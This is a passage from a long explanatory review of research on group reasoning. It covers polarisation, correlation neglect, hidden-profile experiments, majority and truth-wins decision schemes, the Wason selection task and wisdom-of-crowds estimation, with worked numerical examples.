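This may still be consistent with the urn experiments, in which people relied too much on their own signals. Imitating earlier people was usually the right thing to do in those experiments, so it was hard to tell sensible imitation from excessive imitation. People may give too little weight to one or two others while treating a large crowd as far better informed than it is. Eyster and colleagues cite a 2015 study by March and Ziegelmeyer that fits this explanation, in which well-informed people tended to lose out when a large enough crowd of less-informed people contradicted them.

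The four-at-a-time game is not much like a conversation. Students could not ask where a number had come from, whereas a person who heard a colleague announce −2,046 would presumably ask. Repetition is also harder to notice in real discussions, since opinions come without a record of who had heard whom. Eyster and colleagues accept that their results could overstate or understate the problem outside the laboratory. But the game's structure is fairly common. Students rate courses at the end of each term and passengers rate airlines after each flight, often having seen the previous ratings.

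### Are polarising groups irrational?

If agreement sometimes justifies more confidence, a group that polarises has not necessarily made a mistake. Philosophers and economists disagree about how far this argument justifies polarisation. Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the rationality of the members (how sensibly they use what they know) with the reliability of the group (how often it is right when it is confident).

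*Group Polarization in a Model of Information Aggregation* (Roux and Sobel, 2015) gives the most favourable account. In its model, everyone is rational and wants the same outcome, and groups simply have more information than individuals. The paper shows that, under some conditions, the best decisions for groups vary more than the best decisions for individuals. The three people with separate sources are an example. Each person alone always ends up at 67% or 33%, depending on their source, but a third of the groups end up at 89% or 11%. Groups would therefore appear more extreme than individuals, although nobody had made an error.

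A group can even be right to reject what all its members recommended separately. *Information Aggregation and Group Decisions* (Sobel, 2006) found that, without restrictions on the kind of evidence people have, their separate recommendations place no limits on the group's best decision. Suppose one doctor knows only that a patient has taken one drug, and a second doctor knows only that the patient has taken another. Each drug is safe alone, so both doctors would send the patient home, but the combination is dangerous. Once they share what they know, they should keep the patient in hospital. Comparing opinions before and after a discussion is therefore not enough to judge whether a shift was reasonable.

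These models show that polarisation can be rational, but not that it usually is, because they assume that members pool their information perfectly. If the three people had all read the same report, perfect pooling would leave them at 67%, and any movement beyond that would need another explanation.

Sunstein (2006), in *Deliberating Groups versus Prediction Markets (or Hayek's Challenge to Habermas)*, takes a less favourable view and argues that polarisation may lead even rational people to "unjustified extremism". This can happen if the three readers have good reason to believe that their sources are separate when they are not. For example, each may have read the story in a different newspaper without knowing that all three newspapers copied it from one agency. Moving to 8 to 1 is then rational for each of them given what they know, but the group is overconfident because the evidence supports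 only 2 to 1.

The same defence does not apply to the move to 512 to 1. By the second round, each person has watched the others revise their odds after listening, so they have every reason to suspect that the new figures partly reflect their own opinion, whatever the original sources were. Sunstein's claim therefore holds when the overlap is hidden, but it is much weaker when people can see the repetition for themselves.

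In *Learning from Shared News*, Bowen, Dmitriev and Galperti model people who know that some of their friends pass on news selectively, but who may misjudge how selective those friends are. They otherwise revise their beliefs correctly. Even a slight misjudgement can make their beliefs drift apart if the news is of low enough quality.

### Trust, memory and collective fault

Other models concern people who reason well but within ordinary human limits. The philosopher Erik Olsson, in *A Bayesian Simulation Model of Group Deliberation and Polarization* (2013), simulated people who revise their trust in a source along with their opinion. They trust a source more when it agrees with them, so its next statement affects them more. Glaeser and Sunstein, in *Why Does Balanced News Produce Unbalanced Views?*, similarly argue that people with opposite convictions can reasonably draw opposite conclusions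 from the same message, because each judges its truth by what they already believe.

Suppose a believer thinks a claim is 80% likely and a sceptic thinks it is 20% likely. Both think there is a 60% chance that a commentator is a good guide, who is right nine times in ten, and a 40% chance that the commentator is a bad guide, who is wrong nine times in ten. The commentator then supports the claim twice. Suppose also that both listeners track their opinion of the claim and their trust in the commentator as two separate numbers.

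| | Believer's opinion | Believer's trust | Sceptic's opinion | Sceptic's trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| After the first statement | 85% | 81% | 26% | 35% |
| After the second statement | 94% | 94% | 17% | 19% |

After the first statement, the sceptic thinks the commentator is probably a bad guide, and so treats the second as evidence against the claim. The two listeners now disagree more than they did at the start, although they heard the same statements.

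But the sceptic has counted one doubt twice. Doubt about the claim lowered the sceptic's trust in the commentator, and the lower trust then increased the doubt. A sceptic who remembered this connection would have moved from 20% to about 27%, and a believer who did the same would have moved from 80% to about 86%. So a large part of the polarisation in this example comes from correlation neglect within each person's own reasoning. The error is forgivable, because few people could keep track of such connections for every source they know. People who reason perfectly can also move apart, for example if they start with different levels of trust in the commentator.

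The three readers of one report may also come to trust each other too much. Each may take the others' agreement as a sign that they are good judges, and listen to them more closely in future. Agreement would be some evidence of reliability if the readers had used separate sources, but these three would have agreed whether or not the report was any good.

Opinions can also diverge without any difference in trust. *Diverging Opinions* (Andreoni and Mylovanov, 2012) shows in a model and an experiment that this can happen when people form one overall opinion from two kinds of information. For example, if two colleagues read that a job applicant is brilliant but careless, one may think better of the applicant and the other worse, depending on what each thought the job needed. This kind of disagreement about the same evidence is different from a like-minded group moving further in the direction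 it already leaned.

*Rational Social and Political Polarization* (Singer et al., 2019) simulates people who exchange reasons for and against a claim but can remember only a limited number of them. If they make room by forgetting weak reasons that conflict with their overall view, the population can split into lasting camps. Singer and colleagues argue that forgetting in this way is a reasonable way to manage a limited memory, because it keeps a person's reasons coherent.

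Suppose again that three people each know two arguments for a claim and one against, all different and each doubling the odds for its side. Pooling all nine arguments justifies odds of 8 to 1, but suppose each person can remember only six. If they forget the three arguments against, the six in favour give odds of 64 to 1, or 98%. If they forgot three at random, they would remember four in favour and two against on average, which gives odds of about 4 to 1. People who forget selectively may respond correctly to what they remember and still be far too confident. They could correct for this if they knew that they tended to forget opposing arguments, so whether they are rational depends on whether it is fair to expect them to know this about themselves.

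In *The Philosophy of Group Polarization* (2021), the philosophers Fernando Broncano-Berrocal and J. Adam Carter consider whether the fault, when polarisation goes wrong, is a bias or an intellectual vice, and whether it belongs to the individual members or to the group as a whole. They conclude that it is best understood as a collective vice.

This fits the three newspaper readers fairly well. No member has reasoned badly, but a group that never asks where its members' opinions came from has a defective way of forming beliefs, and the defect would remain if equally sensible people replaced them. It fits the move to 512 to 1 less well, because each member there makes a mistake they could have avoided alone. The word "vice" does not suit the group with three separate sources, because that group would have been wrong not to polarise from 67% to 89%.

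## Why does discussion leave out what only one member knows?

A group that counts one report three times gives too much weight to evidence its members have in common. Groups can also give too little weight to evidence that only one member has. Psychologists study this with hidden profiles, tasks in which a group can find the best option only by pooling facts that different members hold separately. The two doctors who each knew about one of a patient's drugs faced this kind of problem. In this research, a fact is "shared" if every member knows it before the discussion and "unshared" if only one does.

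*Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives an example in which three people choose between two candidates:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts all three members know | 3 bad | 3 good |
| Facts only the first member knows | 2 good | 2 bad |
| Facts only the second member knows | 2 good | 2 bad |
| Facts only the third member knows | 2 good | 2 bad |
| **What each member sees** | **2 good, 3 bad** | **3 good, 2 bad** |
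| **The full set** | **6 good, 3 bad** | **3 good, 6 bad** |

If all the facts matter equally, A is clearly better, but each member's own information favours B. A secret ballot would elect B unanimously, so combining their separate judgments without discussion would not help. The members can find out that A is better only by telling one another what they know.

### Choosing a student president

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested whether groups do this. They asked groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president, each described by 16 facts. Candidate A had eight good points, four bad and four neutral, while B and C each had four good, four bad and eight neutral.

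In some groups, every member read all the facts. In others, each member read only two of A's eight good points but all four of the bad ones. In some of these groups, the facts made B look best to every member, while in the rest they made B look best to two members and C to the other two. Together, the four members of each group had all the facts. The researchers warned everyone that other members might have different information.

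| | Members who preferred A before discussion | Members who preferred A after discussion | Groups that chose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone had all the facts | 67% | 85% | 83% |
| Facts divided, B looked best | 25% | 20% | 24% |
| Facts divided, B or C looked best | 21% | 17% | 12% |

Overall, 83% of groups with full information chose A, compared with 18% of groups with divided information. When the facts made B look best, support for B rose from 61% before discussion to 75% after it. This resembles group polarisation, but the theory of persuasive arguments does not predict it. In a hidden profile, the arguments that members have not yet heard mostly oppose the popular choice, so exchanging them should have reduced support for B.

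The discussions passed errors on more than they amplified them. Support for A fell by only about four people out of 84 in one condition and three out of 72 in the other. More strikingly, talking did not help when it could have helped a great deal.

Members' initial preferences predicted the group's choice very well. Of the 47 groups in which one candidate had the most support at the start, 43 chose that candidate. Seven groups with divided information chose A, but each included at least two members who already preferred A. Stasser and Titus had expected groups split between B and C to examine the facts more thoroughly, but these groups did no better than the others. *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, a later paper by Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, reports an experiment with 135 groups whose results were more favourable to dissent.

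Before and after the discussion, members also wrote down what they remembered. In the groups with divided information, they remembered more of the winner's good points afterwards, although most had already read these. They did not reliably remember more of the winner's bad points, which other members could have told them.

### How often does a fact come up?

Stasser and Titus explained their results by modelling discussion as biased sampling. Members mention only some of what they know, so a fact that more people know is more likely to come up, even if nobody is biased or afraid to speak. If each person who knows a fact mentions it with probability 0.3, a fact known to all four members of a group comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, while a fact known to only one member comes up 30% of the time.

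Several experiments have found that groups tend to discuss what all members know more than what only one member knows. Larson, Foster-Fishman and Keys (1994) reported in *Information sharing in decision-making groups* that groups choosing a lecturer discussed much more of their shared information than their unshared information. In *Diagnosing groups* (Larson, Christensen and colleagues, 1996), teams of three physicians diagnosing two hypothetical cases were also more likely to discuss shared facts, and they brought them up earlier.

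The probability of 0.3 is only an illustration, but it is close to the rate in a recent experiment. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), groups of three chose between candidates for a faculty job. Groups without a facilitator mentioned an average of 1.7 of the six unshared facts about the best candidate, or 28%.

The same arithmetic shows how much members would have to say to solve Stasser and Titus's problem. When B looked best to everyone, each member started with two good and four bad points about A, and with four good points and one bad about B. Counting good points minus bad ones, B was ahead by 3 to −2, a lead of 5. The other members knew six more good points about A and three more bad points about B, and each one mentioned would reduce the lead by 1. If members mention each unshared fact with probability q, B's average lead after discussion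 is therefore

5 − 9q

If members mention 30% of what they alone know (q = 0.3), B is still ahead by 2.3. A overtakes B only if they mention more than 56%. Even a fairly open discussion could therefore leave the group with the wrong candidate.

But sampling can't be the whole explanation. Every new fact counted against B or in favour of A, so sampling predicts that discussion should have weakened the preference for B, but the preference grew stronger. Stasser and Titus suggested that members also select facts that support their current preference, because these come to mind more easily and because people expect one another to argue for their own side. Members may also have simply gone along with the majority.

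### Shared facts shape everyone's first opinion

A fact that everyone in a group knows can have more influence than one only a single member knows, even if nobody mentions it. Suppose three teachers estimate a student's grade, and learning that the student has missed many classes lowers a teacher's estimate by 6 points. Before discussion starts, their average estimate falls by 6 points if all three know about the absences, but by only 2 if one does. A group that adopts its average will therefore give the fact three times as much weight when everyone knows it.

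In *The Common Knowledge Effect* (Gigone and Hastie, 1993), members of three-person groups read short descriptions of students and estimated their grades in a course, first separately and then together. Facts that all three members had read influenced the group's estimate more than facts that only one had read, which is called the common-knowledge effect. But once the researchers accounted for the members' separate estimates, the number of people who had read a fact made no further difference. Shared facts apparently had more influence because they had shaped more members' opinions before the discussion.

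In Gigone and Hastie's study, the groups' estimates after discussion were no more accurate than the average of their members' individual estimates. Members were not aware that shared facts had influenced them more than unshared ones.

Mentioning unshared facts can still help. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. These groups also talked more about shared facts, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much unshared information they discussed. The two findings are compatible if groups benefit from unshared facts but usually mention too few of them to do better than an average.

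### What if members hear all the facts?

Getting everyone to say everything they know may not lead them to the best choice. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) gave people misleading partial information about job candidates, then had them read a transcript of a discussion in which all the facts came out. Most people still failed to identify the best candidate. They rated facts that fitted their first preference as better information than facts that contradicted it, and this difference helped to explain why they stuck to their choice.

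The speakers in the transcript confirmed the shared facts, which may have made those facts look more reliable. Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, therefore gave some people information that favoured candidate C, while the facts the other speakers confirmed favoured candidate B. Candidate A was again the best. After reading everything, 58% still chose C, and only 23% chose A. People were just as likely to keep their first choice as when the other speakers' facts supported it.

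The second experiment used lists of facts instead of a transcript. Some people read one list, chose a candidate, and then received two more lists that completed the set. Others received all three lists at once. Everyone could take as long as they liked.

| | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| Individuals who chose after one list, then saw the other two | 25% |
| Individuals who saw all three lists at once | 78% |
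| Groups of three who each read one list and then talked | 7% |

People in both conditions ended up with the same facts, so it should not have mattered that some had chosen early. Faulmüller and colleagues think people may look harder for weaknesses in a fact that contradicts what they believe, and so find more of them. Although it is often sensible to check a surprising claim carefully, people here had no good reason to doubt the other lists, because their first favourite had looked best only because of how the experimenters divided the facts.

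The samples were small, with 16 people in the first row and 15 groups in the third. The first list was also labelled "your information" for people who made an early choice but attributed to a colleague for the others, and people tend to trust their own information more.

We can roughly estimate how groups would do if every fact came out by assuming that each member would then have a 25% chance of recognising the best candidate. With majority voting, a group of three would succeed if at least two members recognised the best candidate, which has a probability of 3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³, or 16%. If one member who saw the answer could always convince the other two, the probability would be 1 − 0.75³, or 58%. Even then, 42% of groups would choose the wrong candidate. The 16% figure is probably closer for hiring decisions, because it is hard to prove that one candidate is better than another.

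Getting people to say a little more may therefore achieve little. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, had 281 groups of five choose a city to host a sporting event. Groups with a language model as facilitator mentioned more facts than groups without one, but did not make significantly better decisions. Members may have discounted the new facts, or the groups may still have mentioned too few. In the student president example, raising q from 0.3 to 0.5 would leave B ahead by half a point.

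### How large is the effect across studies?

The main meta-analysis, by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), covers 65 studies. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) reports that groups in these studies discussed much more shared than unshared information. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had full information. This probably refers to odds. If groups with full information were right 80% of the time, their odds of success would be 4 to 1. One eighth of that is 1 to 2, so groups with a hidden profile would be right 33% of the time.

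In the meta-analysis, larger groups also tended to have longer discussions and spend a greater share of the time on shared facts, as the sampling model would predict. If each member again has a 0.3 probability of mentioning a fact they know, a fact that everyone knows comes up 66% of the time in a group of three and 94% in a group of eight, while a fact that only one member knows comes up 30% of the time in both.

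A later, much narrower meta-analysis, *Gender, Hidden Profiles and the Individual Preference Effect*, combines nine of its authors' own studies to examine whether men and women differ in how much their initial preferences affect their decisions.

The effect still appears in recent experiments. In the study by Córdova and colleagues, all three members chose the best candidate in only 15 of the 46 groups without a facilitator (33%), no better than if each group had picked one of the three candidates at random. This task should have been easier than the one Stasser and Titus set, because each member's facts favoured a different candidate, so someone in every group had reason to argue for the best one.

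### Is the task designed to make groups fail?

Researchers choose the facts in a hidden profile so that members' first opinions will be wrong. It is fair to object that this says little about ordinary meetings, where first opinions may well be right. Stasser and Titus themselves described four ways to distribute seven arguments for A and four for B among three people:

| Distribution | What each member knows | First preference |
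|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows everything | 7 for A, 4 for B | A |
| Both sides' arguments divided evenly | 3 for A, 2 for B | A |
| A few of A's arguments unshared | 5 for A, 4 for B | A |
| Most of A's arguments unshared | 3 for A, 4 for B | B |

The last distribution is the only one in which any member's own facts favour the wrong option. In the other three, every member's own facts favour A, so the group would choose correctly even if nobody mentioned a fact that only they knew.

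Hidden profiles would also be rare if people picked up facts at random. If each of the three people had an even chance of knowing each of the 11 arguments, independently of the others, each person would have about an 11% chance of knowing more arguments for B than for A. This would mislead at least two of the three about 3.6% of the time, and all three about once in 700 cases.

But people don't pick up facts at random. Everyone on a hiring committee reads the same application, which lists the candidate's strengths, while one member may have heard privately about a problem in the candidate's last job. If what everybody knows tends to favour one side, hidden profiles could be much more common than they would be by chance.

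The task is also a fair test of one of the main reasons for holding a discussion. If members already favour the right answer individually, a vote is enough. Discussion can help most when their combined knowledge supports an answer that none of them would choose alone, but the experiments show that groups often miss it.

Laboratory groups may be worse than groups of colleagues at bringing out what only one member knows, because most of them consist of strangers. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups of three a case with several suspects. Groups of strangers were the most likely to name the right suspect when everyone had all the clues, but groups in which at least two people knew each other did better when members held important clues separately. People who knew each other tended to pool their information, while strangers tended to combine their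 opinions. This agrees with Leana's finding that students who had worked together shared more information than strangers, and it is another reason to doubt that friendly groups are especially prone to error.

Nobody has a good estimate of how often real decisions contain a hidden profile. Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2007) write in *Group Decision-Making under Conditions of Distributed Knowledge* that groups of employees increasingly make decisions with knowledge spread among their members. A hidden profile requires much more than that, since divided knowledge usually need not mislead anyone.

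Córdova and colleagues mention the attacks of 11 September 2001, before which several American agencies each held clues to the plot. The official commission blamed a culture of restricting information for the failure to combine those clues, which is a different problem from people in one room failing to mention what they know. Investigators also examined this case because it ended in disaster. To count hidden profiles fairly, researchers would need to know what every member knew before many ordinary decisions, including the facts nobody mentioned, which meeting minutes do not record.

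## When do groups correct their members' mistakes, and when do they enlarge them?

In hidden-profile experiments, groups miss answers that their members could have found by pooling what they know. On some other tasks, groups do far better than their members alone. Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996) concluded in *Bias in Judgment* that whether groups or individuals are more biased depends on several things, above all on how a group turns its members' opinions into one decision.

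### Five people who are usually wrong

Suppose five people answer a question that has one right and one wrong answer, and each independently has a 60% chance of being wrong.

| Members who are right | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 7.8% | 25.9% | 34.6% | 23.0% | 7.7% | 1.0% |

Suppose five people each have a 40% chance of answering a question correctly, independently of one another. If the group adopts the majority's answer, it is wrong whenever two or fewer members are right, which happens 68% of the time. That is worse than one member alone, who is wrong 60% of the time. If one correct member can convince all the others, the group is wrong only when nobody is right, which happens 8% of the time.

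Kerr and colleagues made such comparisons using social decision schemes, a method the psychologist James Davis introduced in 1973. A scheme gives the probability of each group decision for every possible initial split of opinion among the members. The next table applies several schemes to a group of five, first when most people get the question wrong and then when most get it right.

| What decides the group's answer | Group is wrong if each member is wrong 60% of the time | Group is wrong if each member is wrong 30% of the time |
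|---|---|---|
| The view of one member chosen at random | 60% | 30% |
| The majority | 68% | 16% |
| Chance, with any answer that has a supporter equally likely | 53% | 42% |
| Two correct members can convince the rest | 34% | 3% |
| One correct member can convince the rest | 8% | 0.2% |
| One mistaken member can convince the rest | 99% | 83% |

Majority rule amplifies whichever answer is already more common. In the 1992 American presidential election, Bill Clinton's lead of about 6 points among voters became 37 points in the electoral college, because nearly every state gives all its electors to the candidate who comes first there. The effect is stronger in larger groups, but larger groups are also more likely to include someone with the right answer. If eleven people are each independently wrong 60% of the time, and one correct member is enough to convince the rest, the group is wrong only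 0.4% of the time.

According to Kerr and colleagues, majority schemes have the widest empirical support and describe fairly well how groups settle on attitudes, bets and jury verdicts. The scheme in which a group is equally likely to choose any answer that has a supporter fits only a few unusual tasks, though it might also apply when members care little about the question or a lot about harmony.

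### What lets one person convince the rest?

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin explained the difference between these schemes by demonstrability, which is how easily a member can prove a correct answer to the others. In 1986, he and Alan Ellis listed four conditions for it. The members must share a system for judging answers, such as the rules of arithmetic. The group must have enough information to find the answer. Members who have not found it must be able to recognise it when somebody proposes it. A member who has found it must have the ability, motivation and time to explain it.

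When a task meets all four conditions, one correct member is usually enough for the group to get the right answer. When it meets them only partly, a correct member may need an ally, as in the fourth row of the table. When it doesn't meet them, members have little to judge by except how many people hold each view, so the group tends to adopt the majority's view. Sunstein quotes a 1997 review by Gigone and Hastie which found that on tasks without easily demonstrable solutions, groups tend to perform at the level of their average member.

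The hiring tasks in hidden-profile experiments fail the third condition, because even members who have heard all the facts often don't recognise the best candidate.

The first condition requires only that members share a standard, and that standard can be mistaken. Kerr and colleagues point out that Galileo's inquisitors found it obviously correct that everything revolves around the earth, although he could show them that Jupiter had moons. In a group like this, one member who states the familiar fallacy may win everybody over, as in the last row of the table. The group is then wrong 83% of the time, even if each person is wrong only 30% of the time.

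A shared standard can also settle questions that have no logically correct answer. In American football, a team that is one point behind after a late touchdown can kick for an almost certain tie or try a harder play that would win the game. Laughlin and Christopher Earley found in 1982 that people treat going for the win as plainly correct, because they think the purpose of competitive sport is to win. Some of the shifts towards risk in the early experiments may have happened this way, when one or two bold members appealed to a value that everyone accepted.

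### Which biases do groups enlarge?

Kerr and colleagues found fewer than 30 studies that had compared individuals with groups on the same bias. The studies covered 15 biases, with only one study for seven of them. Groups enlarged a bias somewhat more often than they reduced it, but neither pattern dominated.

- **Enlarged.** Groups were more influenced than individuals by sunk costs, meaning that they were more willing to keep putting money into a failing project because they had already spent a lot on it. Mock juries were more influenced than individual jurors by spurious arguments from lawyers.
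- **Reduced.** Groups were less likely to keep believing a theory after its evidence had been discredited, and less likely to explain people's behaviour by their character when circumstances explained it. They were also slightly less prone to hindsight bias, the feeling that one knew the outcome all along.
- **Mixed.** Results conflicted for overconfidence, for neglect of background statistics, and for framing, in which people choose differently when the same outcomes are described as gains or as losses.

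Most findings in the first two entries come from single studies, so the list is a weak guide to any particular bias. Majority rule explains some of the mixed results better than the type of bias does. For example, people make the conjunction error, one of the listed biases, when they judge it more likely that two things are both true than that one of them is. Groups made this error more often than individuals on problems where most individuals made it, and less often where few did. The majority row in the table shows the same pattern, with errors rising from 60% to 68% but falling from 30% to 16%.

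Majority rule can enlarge a bias in one case and reduce the same bias in another. Suppose an irrelevant fact about a defendant makes each juror 10 percentage points more likely to vote guilty, and a panel of five decides by majority. In a close case, where the fact raises each juror's probability from 50% to 60%, the panel's probability of convicting rises from 50% to 68%, so the bias grows to 18 points. In a strong case, where each juror's probability rises from 85% to 95%, the panel's rises only from 97.3% to 99.9%, so the bias shrinks to less than 3 points. Most of the jury studies that Kerr and colleagues reviewed found that deliberation enlarged such biases, but at least one found the opposite. Differences in the strength of the evidence could be part of the reason.

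*Propagation of individual bias through group judgment* reports a similar pattern in two experiments on judging probabilities. Majority rule combined people's information well on some problems but failed to reduce their bias on the hardest ones.

### A puzzle that groups solve and individuals don't

The best evidence that discussion can correct mistakes comes from a logic puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1966. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other?

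The answer is A and 7. Most people see that A matters, and many add the 4, which can't break the rule whatever is on its back. The 7 breaks the rule if there is a vowel on the other side. *Reasoning as a social competence*, by the cognitive scientists Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier, notes that only about 10% of people solve the puzzle, although the logic is elementary.

David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the Wason selection task to college students in 1998, some working alone and others in groups of five or six. Only 9% of the individuals solved it, compared with 75% of the groups. Later experiments found smaller but still large differences, with 9% of individuals and 50% of groups solving it in Boris Maciejovsky and David Budescu's 2007 study, and 20% and 63% in a 2016 study by Mercier and colleagues.

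If each person has a 9% chance of finding the answer alone, a group of five that followed its majority would succeed less than 1% of the time, so conformity can't explain the result. A group in which one correct member could always convince the rest would succeed 38% of the time with five members and 43% with six. Moshman and Geil's groups did considerably better, although there were only 20 groups. Some apparently reached an answer that none of their members would have found alone, for instance because one member saw that the 4 was irrelevant and another saw that the 7 was not.

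The selection task suits groups unusually well because it gives them three advantages that a hiring committee lacks: everyone has all the information, everyone understands what it would mean for a card to break the rule, and explaining why the 7 matters takes a few seconds.

### Does reasoning work best in an argument?

Mercier and Sperber drew a much broader conclusion from results like these. Their argumentative theory, which *Natural born arguers* summarises, claims that the main function of reasoning is to find arguments that will persuade others and to judge the arguments others offer. This would explain why people mostly think of reasons for what they already believe, as an advocate needs to. The habit does little harm when somebody else argues for the other side, because the two people divide the work of finding arguments, but both have to listen and be ready to change their minds.

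The same habit does harm when nobody disagrees. A person thinking alone collects reasons for a first guess and becomes more confident in it, and so does a group whose members all lean the same way. The theory therefore predicts both group polarisation and the success of groups on the selection task. It also fits the slight rise in extremity that Li and colleagues found after written reflection.

However, the experiments support the claim about when reasoning works well more than the claim about why it evolved. As long as people can recognise a good argument, groups would do well on the selection task whatever reasoning evolved to do. Disagreement alone is also not enough for a group to correct its mistakes, since Stasser and Titus's divided groups did no better than their united ones, presumably because nobody could prove which candidate was best.

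Moshman later reviewed the evidence on reasoning in small groups and reached a more cautious view than results from the selection task alone would suggest. Groups are sometimes more rational than any of their members and sometimes less so, and better group reasoning seems to depend on respect for reasons and for persons.

### Seeing other people's estimates

Estimates of a quantity are a harder case, because members can end up anywhere on a scale and usually can't prove that a number is right. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested 144 students in Zurich in groups of 12. Each student gave five successive estimates for each of six facts about Switzerland, such as the number of murders in 2006. Between estimates, they saw the group's average on two of the questions, everyone's individual estimates on another two, and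 nothing on the last two, which were the control. The students earned money for accurate estimates but not for agreeing with each other.

Most of the students' first guesses were too low, and a few were enormously too high, so Lorenz and colleagues measured the group's answer by the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the guesses and keeps a few huge numbers from dominating. By this measure, seeing others' estimates greatly reduced the differences within groups but did not significantly reduce the group's error. The students also became more confident. Sunstein cites a similar 1995 finding by Chip Heath and Rich Gonzalez that talking to others made people more confident in their decisions without necessarily improving them.

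A narrower range of guesses can mislead an outsider even if the average doesn't change. Suppose the truth is 100 and four people guess 60, 80, 90 and 110, which average 85. If everyone then moves halfway to the average, the guesses become 72.5, 82.5, 87.5 and 97.5. The average is still 85, but the truth is now higher than every guess. Lorenz and colleagues found a milder version of this. After students had seen others' estimates, the truth was less central among their guesses, and an observer had to include about one more guess on each side of the middle to be sure of covering it.

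But the word "undermine" in the title is too strong for these results. The group's error fell slightly, and the Diversity Prediction Theorem implies that if the variance falls and the group's error does not rise, the members must have become more accurate on average. In the four-person example, the average squared error of the members falls from 550 to 306. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* reports a similar gain in a game where groups of six estimated proportions. The median individual error, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after people first saw one another's estimates, and to 9.8 after the next round.

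### Who influences whom

In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) randomly assigned people to online networks of 40, where they saw their contacts' estimates, or to a control group that revised its estimates without seeing anyone else's. In decentralised networks, where everyone had the same number of contacts, the average estimate became more accurate. In centralised networks, where one person had far more contacts than the others, the average improved or worsened depending on that person.

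If everyone in a decentralised network averaged the guesses they saw, the group's mean would not move. Becker and colleagues say the mean improved because people with more accurate guesses tended to change them less, and so had more influence on the others. In the earlier example, with guesses of 70, 90 and 110 and a truth of 100, the group settles on 90 if everyone has equal influence. If the people who guessed 90 and 110 are half as willing to move, their guesses count double, and the group settles on (70 + 2 × 90 + 2 × 110) / 5, or 94, which reduces the error from 10 to 6.

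Stubborn extremists could pull a group outwards by the same arithmetic, so stubbornness helps only if stubborn people are more often right. If the person who guessed 70 is the stubborn one, the group settles on 85. Stubborn people probably are right more often on trivia questions, because people who know something about the subject have a reason to stick to their guess. On a question with a popular misconception, the people who are surest may be wrong.

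Becker (2018), in a dissertation with the same title, adds an experiment on financial forecasts and concludes that social influence can improve the accuracy of individuals as well as groups under the right conditions. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) uses a network model to argue that we should expect the conflicting results in this field. Communication should reliably improve the average when everyone has equal influence, but when one person dominates, it should do so only if that person happens to pull the average towards the truth.

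Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of a centralised network also depends on how the initial estimates are distributed. The Zurich data show why. The population density of Switzerland was 184 people per square kilometre. The students' median guess was 130, but a few huge guesses raised the ordinary mean to 2,644. If all the students had adopted the guess of one person chosen at random, about half the time that guess would have been 130 or lower, and so off by at most 184. The mean was off by 2,460. A dominant speaker would therefore often have improved on the ordinary mean, but rarely on the geometric mean, which was 132.

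*Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), which models people as particles that drift towards one another, also concludes that whether social influence helps or harms depends on how accurate and how varied the initial guesses are.

### Talking in small groups, then averaging

In these experiments, people saw numbers but heard no reasons. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (2018), by Joaquin Navajas and colleagues, reports an experiment in which people could talk. A crowd of 5,180 people answered general-knowledge questions alone, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and agreed on answers. Averaging the answers of four groups, or 20 people, was more accurate than averaging the first guesses of thousands.

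Discussion can help here because averaging alone leaves a shared bias in place. Suppose guesses are 20 units too low on average. The average of thousands of guesses will still be about 20 too low, a squared error of 400. Suppose discussion within groups halves this bias to 10 by exposing careless assumptions. If the groups' answers vary randomly and independently with a standard deviation of 20, the average of four groups has an expected squared error of 10² + 20²/4, or 200. A single group's would be 10² + 20², or 500, which is worse than the crowd's 400. Having separate groups matters as much as the discussion, because their independent random errors partly cancel when averaged.

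In *Why groups perform better than individuals at quantitative judgment tasks*, Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt propose that group members become more accurate themselves while they work together, which could explain why discussion might reduce the bias. Researchers had usually assumed that groups estimate well because they give more weight to their most competent members.

The three main experiments are therefore compatible. Lorenz and colleagues gave everyone the same numbers, which brought estimates together but changed the average little. Error fell slightly, as Becker and colleagues would predict for decentralised groups like these. Lorenz and colleagues instead suspect that on some questions students saw the ordinary mean, which was usually far too high, and raised their low guesses towards it. Becker and colleagues found improvement where more accurate people stuck to their estimates.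 Navajas and colleagues let people exchange reasons and kept the groups separate, which preserved differences between groups even as discussion removed them within each one. Their result comes from factual questions that people can partly work out, and it may not extend to forecasts or to questions on which every group would make the same mistake.

### When a correct majority changes its mind

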